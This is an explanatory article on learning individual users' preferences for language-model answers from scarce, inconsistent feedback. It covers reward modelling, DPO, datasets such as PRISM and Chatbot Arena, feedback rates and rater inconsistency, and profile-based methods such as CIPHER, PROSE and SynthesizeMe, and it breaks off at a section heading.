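# Learning what individual users prefer from little and noisy feedback in deployed language models

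## How language models are fitted to preferences, and where one user's data comes in

Personalising a language model means adapting its answers to the individual user. Two people who ask a chatbot to explain inflation may want different things, one a two-line definition and the other a page with worked examples, and both can be right about what helps them. Individual preferences are hard to learn because each person provides only a few, inconsistent judgements, whereas most of what developers know about making answers likeable comes from large collections of judgements by many people. Methods for learning one person's preferences are mostly modifications of the methods for learning everyone's, so this section describes the general methods first.

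A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. At that stage it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers then give it further training, called post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning moves the model towards answers that people like better. Reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Individual taste enters mainly through preference tuning, which Lambert describes as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

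### Comparisons, scores and the Bradley-Terry model

Language models are usually fitted to preferences using pairwise comparisons, which are judgements that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers could instead ask for scores out of ten, but two people who like an answer equally may score it differently. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024, *Chatbot Arena*) chose comparisons for their public voting website because they saw no easy way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard.

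To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, researchers assume that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that people usually but not always pick the answer with the higher one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes this exact:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

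A reward model supplies the scores. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. It is trained on many comparisons, and the penalty for each one is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, which makes its scores agree better with the recorded choices.

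The scores can then train the model that writes the answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts. Their model wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring summaries more probable. They also subtracted from each score a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty discourages the model from producing only one kind of output and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

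*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has a known best solution, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts these probability ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, and β is 0.5, the score difference is 0.5 × ln 4, or about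 0.69, which implies a two in three chance that a person prefers A.

### What a pooled model learns

These formulas have no term for the person who made the choice. A pooled model is one trained this way on everyone's combined feedback, with no information about who gave it.

If 60% of a population always prefer the short answer to a question and 40% always prefer the long one, the short answer wins 60% of comparisons in the pooled data. (The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the same proportions for direct and heavily qualified answers.) The best-fitting score difference is therefore ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of short. Optimisation enlarges this modest lead. If the starting model wrote short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, the formula from Rafailov and colleagues makes short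 answers about 58 times as probable as long ones, so the tuned model writes short answers in 98% of cases.

With a weaker push (β at 1), the model would write short answers 60% of the time. That would match the population's tastes in aggregate, and *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the pooled target as the average of the individual preference distributions. Many people would still get an answer of the length they don't prefer, because the model has no information about who is asking.

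| What the system does | Match for the 60% who want short | Match for the 40% who want long | Match overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers short | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Answers short 60% of the time, at random | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Fits the length to the user | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a starker, hypothetical example. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model predicts 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Its aggregate prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. The example shows why they distinguish personalisation from pluralistic alignment, which aims to represent the range of views in a population, since a system can do well at one and badly at the other.

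A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled preferences can distinguish near-unanimity from an even split, because an even split produces a score difference of zero and near-unanimity produces a large one. Gârbacea's claim that reward models trained on aggregated preferences cannot tell unanimous agreement from an even split is therefore too strong for this model. But the pooled data don't show whether people disagree with each other or are each inconsistent. If 60% of people always choose the shorter response and 40% always choose the longer one, the data look the same as if everyone chose the shorter response 60% of the time. Personalisation could double the number of satisfied users in some populations of the first kind, but it would gain nothing in the second.

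A model fitted to pooled preferences can still reflect some differences between people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that users with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model that learns which style suits which kind of prompt will fit some of them better without any information about who they are. It still fails when two people send the same request but want different answers.

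### Adding the user to the model

The formal remedy is to make the reward depend on the user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalised reward r(x, y, u), which measures how well answer y to prompt x satisfies user u. The Bradley-Terry formula keeps its form but now uses the difference r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u). In the example of the two groups, that difference can be positive for one user and negative for another. The aim is then to give each user a version of the language model that maximises that user's expected reward. In practice these versions share most or all of their parameters, because no individual supplies enough data to train a separate language model.

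A personalised reward model has to predict the preferences of two kinds of user. Seen users contributed data to its training, and the model is tested on whether it can predict their choices on new prompts. Unseen users arrive after training with a handful of examples, or none. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems and measures performance on each. In a deployed product, the problem is usually predicting for unseen users, because new people sign up every day.

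A system can keep what it knows about a user in roughly three places. The simplest is the prompt, where a short written profile ("prefers brief answers, works as a nurse") precedes each request. The second is a searchable history. The system stores the user record, which is everything it holds about the person, such as messages, ratings, choices, edits and saved notes, and looks up the items relevant to the current request. The third is a set of learned numbers, which can be a user embedding or an addition to the model's weights. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, with similar items getting similar lists. A user embedding represents one person and steers the answers. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains small add-on matrices that adjust the effect of the model's original weights without changing them. Guan and colleagues put the size of these add-ons at under 1% of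 the model's parameters.

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of each place where a user's data can enter. A profile is compact but loses detail. A history keeps the detail, but the search may return irrelevant items. Embeddings can capture nuances but don't explicitly describe what the user likes. Separate add-on weights for every user adapt the model more deeply, but they take up storage, and unless the system shares parts of them between users, one user's data doesn't improve another's weights.

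A personalised form of DPO shows how the third option works. In the version Kirk and colleagues used for *PRISM-X*, a learned user embedding goes before the prompt, and the training objective is a weighted sum of two DPO terms. One term uses the embedding of the person who made the comparison, and the other uses a generic embedding shared by all users, which the system also uses for unseen users.

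Some researchers summarise the user in a profile, and others retrieve examples from the user's history. Some describe each user in terms of preference patterns learned from other people, or train a model in advance to adapt from a few examples (few-shot adaptation). Others gather more evidence by interpreting ordinary behaviour such as edits and rephrased requests, asking the user further questions, or predicting feedback the user never gave. A competing view is that a good pooled model leaves these methods little to add. This view is supported by the *PRISM-X* experiment, in which individual data added only marginally to pooled training.

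### Human data sorted by user

Testing any of this requires judgements by real people, with a record of who made which. Three collections recur throughout the research.

PRISM is the dataset best suited to studying individual preferences. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through an online research platform in late 2023. Each participant first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then held about six conversations: two on any topic, two related to their values and two on a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants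 did not see. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a pseudonymous participant.

These ratings convert easily into comparisons, since four rated answers make six pairs. The sample is limited, though, because all participants used English and they skew White, Western and educated. The researchers also instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so PRISM contains little evidence on the preference for short or long answers in the example above.

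Chatbot Arena, later LMArena, has far more data overall but much less from each person. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad"; the site then reveals the models' names. Its operators also use the Bradley-Terry model, but to score whole models for a public ranking rather than single answers. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, fewer than three each on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of over 3 million votes.

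The weak point of Arena data is identifying which votes came from the same person. The data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) have no user identifiers. The public log of 1.8 million votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) has a scrambled identifier derived from the voter's network address, which two people in one office might share. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) started from an Arena release of 33,000 conversations by 13,383 users and kept people with at least five comparisons on prompts where taste could matter and where automated judges disagreed. That left 131 users, about 1%, with a median of seven comparisons each. Similar filtering of PRISM left 723 people, with a median of 22.

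The third collection, Reddit TL;DR, comes from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarisation. Hired labellers made its 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Personalisation researchers use the dataset because some labellers made many comparisons. Bose and colleagues, for example, grouped the data by labeller and used 40 who had each made at least 50 annotations. But Stiennon and colleagues had trained the labellers to share the researchers' idea of a good summary, and monitored whether they did. Differences between the labellers are therefore probably smaller than differences between ordinary users, and some may be mistakes.

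### Pairwise accuracy and win rate

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts a user's choices. Researchers hold back some of the user's comparisons, use the reward model to score both answers in each, and count how often the answer the user chose gets the higher score. Random guessing gets 50% right on average. The highest achievable accuracy is usually below 100% because people are inconsistent. If a user would pick A over B 73% of the time, even a perfect model of that user is right on only 73% of such pairs. Scores can also look low because the data was filtered to keep contentious cases. On data that Ryan and colleagues filtered this way, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no information about the user reached about 57% for Arena and 54% for PRISM.

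Win rate measures a system's outputs directly, as the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers them to another system's. Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries from a small model trained on human feedback beat human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size without such training. Win rate can partly reflect length rather than quality. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their win rate by about five points.

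Finding a judge is the more serious problem for personalisation. Researchers can test a reward model on stored comparisons years later, but a newly written answer needs a new judgement from the same user, who is usually unavailable. Researchers often use another language model instead. Bose and colleagues warn that such judges, usually trained on pooled preferences, favour dominant tastes and undervalue minority ones.

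## Why one person's feedback is scarce, mixed in form and inconsistent

PRISM's participants rated every answer to their opening prompts because that was their task in the study. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes don't have to rate its answers, so companies mostly have to rely on the feedback they volunteer.

### How often people rate answers, and who does

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined the logs of a coding assistant that Google's own engineers use. Over nine weeks, 372 regular users sent it about 36,000 messages and clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of the replies (0.6%), or roughly one rating for every two users. At this rate, the average user would need almost two years to leave six ratings and more than thirty years to leave a hundred.

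Feedback is also scarce in consumer products. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Tencent team, reports 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant (0.16%). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports heart reactions at Meta on about 0.1% of messages. The first rate is per session and the second per message, but both are below 1%.

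Hong and colleagues point out that users have little reason to rate an answer, since doing so does almost nothing to get the task done and brings them little immediate benefit. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 AI products that ask for feedback and describes forms that were hard to find, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what the user might gain. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023, and those who had never used the built-in feedback features most often said they didn't know the features existed.

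In the same survey, daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had worked with AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both associations were weak, and the sample was young, mostly male and not representative. Still, people who volunteer feedback are probably not typical users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that the raters are a self-selected group and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones. For personalisation, the second problem matters as much as the first, because even a user who rates often may do so only after unusually good or bad answers, so the system has to infer what they thought of the rest.

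### What a handful of comparisons can establish

The Bradley-Terry model makes it possible to calculate how little a few judgements reveal. Suppose that a user's choices depend on a single feature of the answers, such as length, and that w is the weight this user gives to it. The model then becomes

ln(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)) = w × (length of A − length of B)

If length is measured in units such that the two answers in each comparison differ by exactly one unit, a weight w of 0.5 means that the user picks the longer answer 62% of the time. A comparison that goes one way with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the Fisher information about w. This is at most 1/4, when p is one half, so n comparisons contribute at most n/4. The standard error of the estimated weight is about one over the square root of the information, so it is at least about 2/√n.

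| Comparisons from one user | Smallest possible standard error | Where 95% of estimates fall if the true weight is 0.5 | The same range as a chance of picking the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.82 | −1.1 to 2.1 | 25% to 89% |
| 22 | 0.43 | −0.3 to 1.3 | 42% to 79% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 53% to 71% |

With six comparisons, a system can't tell whether this user likes longer answers or shorter ones. With 22, the median in the PRISM data that Ryan and colleagues filtered, it still can't. The range excludes zero only from about 62 comparisons onwards, and that is for one feature. (The formula is a large-sample approximation, so the first row is rough.)

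Real data are usually less informative than a comparison between two answers that differ only in length. Answers seldom differ in just one way, so the system has to separate the effect of length from the effects of tone, layout and accuracy. Counting pairs also overstates the amount of evidence, because four rated answers to one prompt make six pairs but contain only three independent differences.

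Recommender systems for films or music face a similar shortage, but they choose from a fixed catalogue in which many people have rated the same items. A language model can write an enormous number of different answers. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) argues that this space is far too large to explore through one user's interactions, so systems have to learn across users. The limit of 2/√n applies only to estimates made from a person's own choices. A method that assumes the person resembles other people can do better, to the extent that the assumption is true.

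### What each kind of feedback can reveal

The few signals that a user does leave come in several forms, each of which answers a different question.

| Form | What a developer learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb up or down | Whether one answer met the user's standard | The reason, and what the user thought of all the answers without a thumb |
| Rating on a scale | How much the user approved of one answer | The reason, and what counts as an average score for this user |
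| Pairwise choice | Which of two answers to the same prompt the user likes better | The reason, and whether either answer was any good |
| Free comment | The reason, sometimes as a direct instruction | Whether it holds for other requests |
| Edit | Exactly which words the user replaced | Whether the change fixed an error, suited the occasion or reflects a lasting taste |
| Follow-up message | That the user wanted something more or something else | Whether the answer was poor or the first request unclear |

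Thumbs ratings and choices between answers are hard to combine because a thumbs-up depends on the user's standard for approval, and a choice doesn't. Suppose two users both give answer A a hidden score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. If the probability of choosing A is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, both users choose A 73% of the time. If the probability of a thumbs-up is the logistic function of the score minus a personal standard, a lenient user with a standard of 0 gives A a thumbs-up 88% of the time and B 73% of the time. A strict user with a standard of 3 does so 27% and 12% of the time. Their ratings differ widely even though they have the same preferences. The standard can't be estimated from choices, which depend only on the difference between the scores, so a system that uses both kinds of feedback must estimate one more number per user from very few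 clicks.

The system also needs a rule for missing feedback. Han and colleagues trained their model to treat an answer without a heart as a zero, although many people who liked an answer presumably didn't leave one.

Rating scales have a similar problem. Suppose one user's ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and another's average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A score of 70 is a mild complaint from the first user and a compliment from the second. The usual remedy is to subtract each user's average and divide by that user's standard deviation. But with only half a dozen ratings, both numbers are uncertain, and the correction also erases any real difference in satisfaction between users. Ratings of whole conversations are even vaguer. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) analysed chats from the Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational systems, in which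 users rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like to talk to the bot again. Some clearly bad conversations got good ratings, and the ratings did not correlate with what users had told the bot in words.

Converting one form of feedback into another can introduce errors, even when done carefully. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1971 finding that people may choose A over B when they see both, yet give B the higher value when they judge each on a numerical scale. Comparisons derived from ratings, as in most work on PRISM, may therefore differ from the choices people would have made directly. The original experiments used gambles, so the effect may be weaker for chatbot answers.

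Written comments carry more detail than clicks, but fewer users leave them. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and 29% had written a comment. Many comments are too vague to act on. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites "wrong" and "The flow is not natural" as typical. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and sorted the obstacles to better feedback by the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, which ask speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and informative enough. People routinely follow these rules when they comment on a colleague's work, so Sharma and colleagues look for the cause of poor feedback in how people interact with chatbots.

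Follow-up messages are much more common than deliberate ratings, but they are hard to interpret. In the 40,000 sessions with 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Someone may repeat a request because the answer was bad or because they want a second version to choose from. Hong and colleagues note that people can also share an answer either because they are delighted with it or because they want to complain about it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) discusses two other possible explanations for a negative follow-up, a badly written prompt and a refusal by the model.

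How satisfied users appear depends partly on the form of their feedback. About three quarters of the Claude thumbs ratings from October and November 2024 were positive, but follow-up messages are more often negative than positive. Nam and colleagues classified about 7% of the engineers' messages as negative in tone and 1% as positive, and *WildFeedback* (2024) found dissatisfaction in 13,582 ChatGPT conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. The figures are not strictly comparable because the products and users differ. Nam and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the gap: users must describe a problem to get it fixed, while praise changes nothing. A system that uses only one form of feedback will therefore misjudge how satisfied its users are.

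### How consistent people are with themselves

Asking the same person the same question twice shows how consistent that person is, which pooled data can't.

The most thorough such study concerns medical choices, not chatbots. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. A session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the characteristics and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks changed their answers to the repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They were most consistent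 when seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

To find out where a person draws the line, a researcher needs their answers to difficult cases, but those are the answers most likely to change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) described this problem in an earlier, smaller study. The information formula leads to the same problem, since a comparison is most useful when p is near one half, which is also when the outcome is hardest to predict.

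There is less evidence for chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one participant had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. The two ratings differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale in 19.9% of these pairs, but for the median participant the share was 56%. Both figures can be right if a few consistent people account for many of the pairs, but the overall rate of inconsistency remains rather uncertain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days picked the same side 68% of the time.

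Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 exact repeats, chosen because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the sample doesn't show how common such changes are. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers class 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, as non-attitudes, meaning the person has no real preference but must enter a number. They call another 14 constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced on one day and evasive on the other.

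Researchers disagree about how much this inconsistency matters for personalisation. The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that people are inconsistent, and someone who picks A three times out of four has a measurable, if weak, preference. Enough data will average out random variation. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but argue that it fails for non-attitudes, where there is nothing to measure, and for responses that depend on wording. In a separate dataset of harm ratings, 16.7% of the pairs of scores that the same person gave to two equivalent wordings differed by more than 30 points. Their argument is strongest for individual users. If a developer has six ratings from one person, a single careless score, perhaps for a greeting, is a sixth of the evidence, so the developer can't rely on errors cancelling out as they might across a million ratings.

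People may not notice when a system has recorded their preference wrongly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators did not notice that researchers had swapped their stated choices. This weakens the safeguard of showing users their past choices and asking for confirmation.

Some changes in a person's preferences are real, and a system should follow them. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely more on the characteristic they cared about most, while others kept changing how much weight they gave to each characteristic. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone whether a given person had reflected, got tired or answered at random. Older data may be out of date, but discarding the older half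 of a short record makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

Instability also made people harder to predict. The personal models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both their answers and their fitted models than for those who were stable in both. Yet for every group, the personal models made fewer errors than a language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's pooled answers. The two kinds of model differ in design as well as in data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using personal data. Each personal model also had at least 144 of the person's own judgements to learn from, all about the same eight characteristics, and no chatbot has that kind of data about a user.

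### Real differences that six conversations cannot pin down

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured how these problems combine in PRISM. They analysed 29,347 first-turn answers rated by 1,396 people, who had a median of six conversations each. They computed twelve text features for each answer. Seven were meant to match qualities whose importance participants had rated in the opening survey; for example, the density of numbers and capitalised words stood for factuality. The other five, including length, lists and refusal language, had no counterpart in the survey. The analysis compared answers to the same prompt from the same person, so generous raters and easy questions could not distort the result.

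Length had the largest effect on scores. With other features held constant, an answer one standard deviation longer than competing answers scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by about 2 points, and phrases expressing caution made almost no difference.

People's stated values poorly predicted which text features they rewarded. Participants who put more emphasis on a quality gave hardly any more weight to the matching feature, and the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the features turned out to be poor measures of the qualities, so this result doesn't show that people lack insight into their own tastes. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model was, they found that people who cared relatively more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that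 others saw as strong on it. This effect averaged 0.93 on the study's scale, compared with 0.08 for the text features. The survey answers were therefore meaningful, but a system couldn't have used them to decide how long an answer should be.

Concrete requests were more useful for that. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave less weight to length when rating answers in other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The link also held when the requests came only from earlier conversations, which are the only ones a deployed system could use. Such requests are uncommon, though. Text-matching rules found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers and 24% asked for longer ones. The rules missed most indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

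Chen and colleagues also tested whether people differ in stable ways. After correcting for multiple tests, they found lasting differences between participants for five of the twelve features. The largest was for length, where the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Part of this apparent inconsistency is a response to the situation, since length counted for more when the prompt was long or the subject controversial.

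Finding out which people differ is harder. The researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the feature weights from each. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.021, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Weights estimated from three of a participant's conversations were therefore almost useless for predicting those estimated from the other three.

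This result is consistent with the finding of stable differences. When Chen and colleagues simulated data with real differences of the size they had estimated, the correlations were between 0.006 and 0.044. Doubling the differences raised them to at most 0.133. The differences can therefore be real even though records this short are too noisy to show them reliably. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how a test's reliability grows as items are added, gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough. Starting from the simulated correlation for length, 0.044, it would take about 65 conversations per person before half the variation in the estimated weights reflected real differences.

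Finally, the study tested whether personal information helped predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher in a conversation held back from training. A simple pooled model got 65.8% of pairs right.

| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the user's concrete comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the user's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
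| Add feature weights estimated from the user's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add nothing personal, but use a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

Adding the most useful personal information corrected 13 predictions in 10,000, while the better pooled model corrected 111. Comments were the only personal information whose gain had a 95% interval entirely above zero (0.02 to 0.24), and that could be luck because the study made twelve comparisons. Personal weights did slightly improve predictions of the scores themselves, which suggests that they captured something about individuals, but too weakly to change the ranking of answers.

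These results come from fairly simple methods applied to short answers from late-2023 models. PRISM capped the length of answers, which probably hid some of the variation in how long people like answers to be, the preference that differed most between them. Longer records might also help. For participants with at least five earlier conversations, knowing their taste for particular models added 0.32 points, but the interval ran from −0.17 to 0.79, so it is unclear whether the gain grows with the number of conversations.

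## Summarising the user in a written profile

Thumbs ratings, choices between responses and edits have no common scale, but a language model can read all three and describe in a sentence what they suggest about the user. A written comment can also give much more information than a click. It takes about 62 comparisons to show that someone moderately prefers longer answers, whereas one message saying "shorter, please" is enough to establish a user's preference for that request and probably for others.

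Profiles also spare the developer from retraining the model for each user. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that such retraining would be expensive for millions of people and could undo the safety testing done before release. One model can also use a profile that another wrote. When Ryan and colleagues gave larger models user descriptions written by smaller ones, the larger models' predictions improved. Users can read and correct a profile, which nobody can do with a user embedding.

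### From three pieces of feedback to one line

Suppose a user leaves three pieces of feedback in a week. She picks a two-line answer about train times over a full-page one. She edits a draft email to a colleague, deleting the pleasantries and turning two paragraphs into bullet points. She gives a thumbs-down to an explanation of how governments measure inflation, with the comment "too much". A language model asked to summarise this feedback might write "Prefers short answers in bullet points."

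That line fits all three pieces of feedback, but it rests on two guesses. It assumes that "too much" meant too long, when she may have meant too much jargon. It also assumes that she wants brevity everywhere because she wanted it for train times and work emails, where almost anyone would. When she later asks for help choosing a pension, she gets four bullet points without the reasoning she wanted, and if she doesn't complain, the line stays in her profile.

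A more cautious note would read: "Work emails: bullet points, no pleasantries. Found one explanation of inflation 'too much', reason unclear." This is more accurate but helps the system little with the pension question. A profile has to generalise to be useful, and the methods below differ mainly in how they prevent wrong generalisations.

### Learning from edits and writing samples

Gao and colleagues studied edits because people who use a writing assistant often correct its drafts anyway. They call their general framework PRELUDE and their method CIPHER. When the user supplies a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents and retrieves the preference description stored with each. A language model merges these descriptions and writes a draft that follows them. If the user edits the draft substantially, the model proposes a preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER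 stores it with the new document. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the merged description instead.

The test had 200 rounds each of summarising documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4 played the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The measure was the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

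| Average edits per document, in tokens | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 165 | 42 |
| True preference in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER therefore cut editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Storing each preference with its document mattered a great deal. Gao and colleagues also tried two methods that wrote a single description for all documents. On summaries, the simulated user had to edit 20% and 35% more with these methods than with no learning because, as in the pension example, a strong instruction in the wrong place is worse than none.

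Even with retrieval, CIPHER mixed up preferences for different document types. For research abstracts, the hidden preference was a tweet-like style with emojis, but CIPHER's description also included bullet points, which were part of the preference for Wikipedia pages. By round 199, its description for film reviews was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". The first part matched the hidden preference, which included nothing whimsical.

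Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found weaknesses in the test. Four of the five hidden preferences for summaries included the word "short", "brief" or "concise", and several other preferences in the test described what a language model does by default. The researchers built a harder version and a method called PROSE, which learns from users' own writing.

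PROSE begins by attempting the same task as the user. It compares its text with the user's, revises its description of the user's preferences to account for the differences, and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into separate claims, such as "uses emojis". A language model scores each claim against the user's other relevant texts, from −2 (contradicted) to 2 (confirmed), and PROSE drops claims with a low average score.

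Given five writing samples from each of nine simulated users, PROSE closed 73% of the gap between knowing nothing about the user and knowing the true preferences, while an adapted CIPHER closed 40%. Most of the gain from PROSE's new steps came from the repeated attempts. Checking claims against other texts added less than two percentage points, partly because many of the deleted claims, such as "be concise and direct", had hardly affected the writing.

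### Keeping the explanations that predict other choices

Choices between answers are harder to explain than edits, because the user hasn't shown what she would change. SynthesizeMe, the method Ryan and colleagues developed, handles this by guessing and checking:

1. A language model looks at two answers, guesses which one the user chose and gives a reason. The method discards the reason if the guess is wrong. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts other comparisons from the same user.
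2. The model turns the surviving reasons into a short description of the user, called a persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method repeats the first step to find the user's most informative past choices. The final prompt contains both the persona and these examples.

Users typically had between 5 and 15 comparisons in total, so an explanation can easily pass the check by luck. If three comparisons are held back and each of ten attempts predicts them by independent coin tosses, the chance that at least one attempt gets all three right is 1 − (7/8)^10, or 74%.

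The table gives the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model at predicting users' choices, on data filtered to keep contentious cases. The results suggest that most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the examples.

| What the model sees | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Past choices only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

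The margins of error are about 4 points for Arena and 1.2 for PRISM, so the persona alone made no clear difference, but the past choices helped on both. Personas looked more useful with an eight-billion-parameter model, once a larger model had worked out the instructions for writing them. On Arena, a persona alone then raised accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%, although the margins of error overlap.

The results may be weak partly because the personas aren't very individual. In 56% of cases, GPT-4o mini judged that the 70-billion-parameter model's persona for a PRISM participant strongly matched what that participant had said they wanted from a language model, but it also found a match in 46% to 47% of cases when the persona belonged to someone else. Most participants could presumably accept a description such as "values accurate, balanced answers".

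### Training the model that writes the profile

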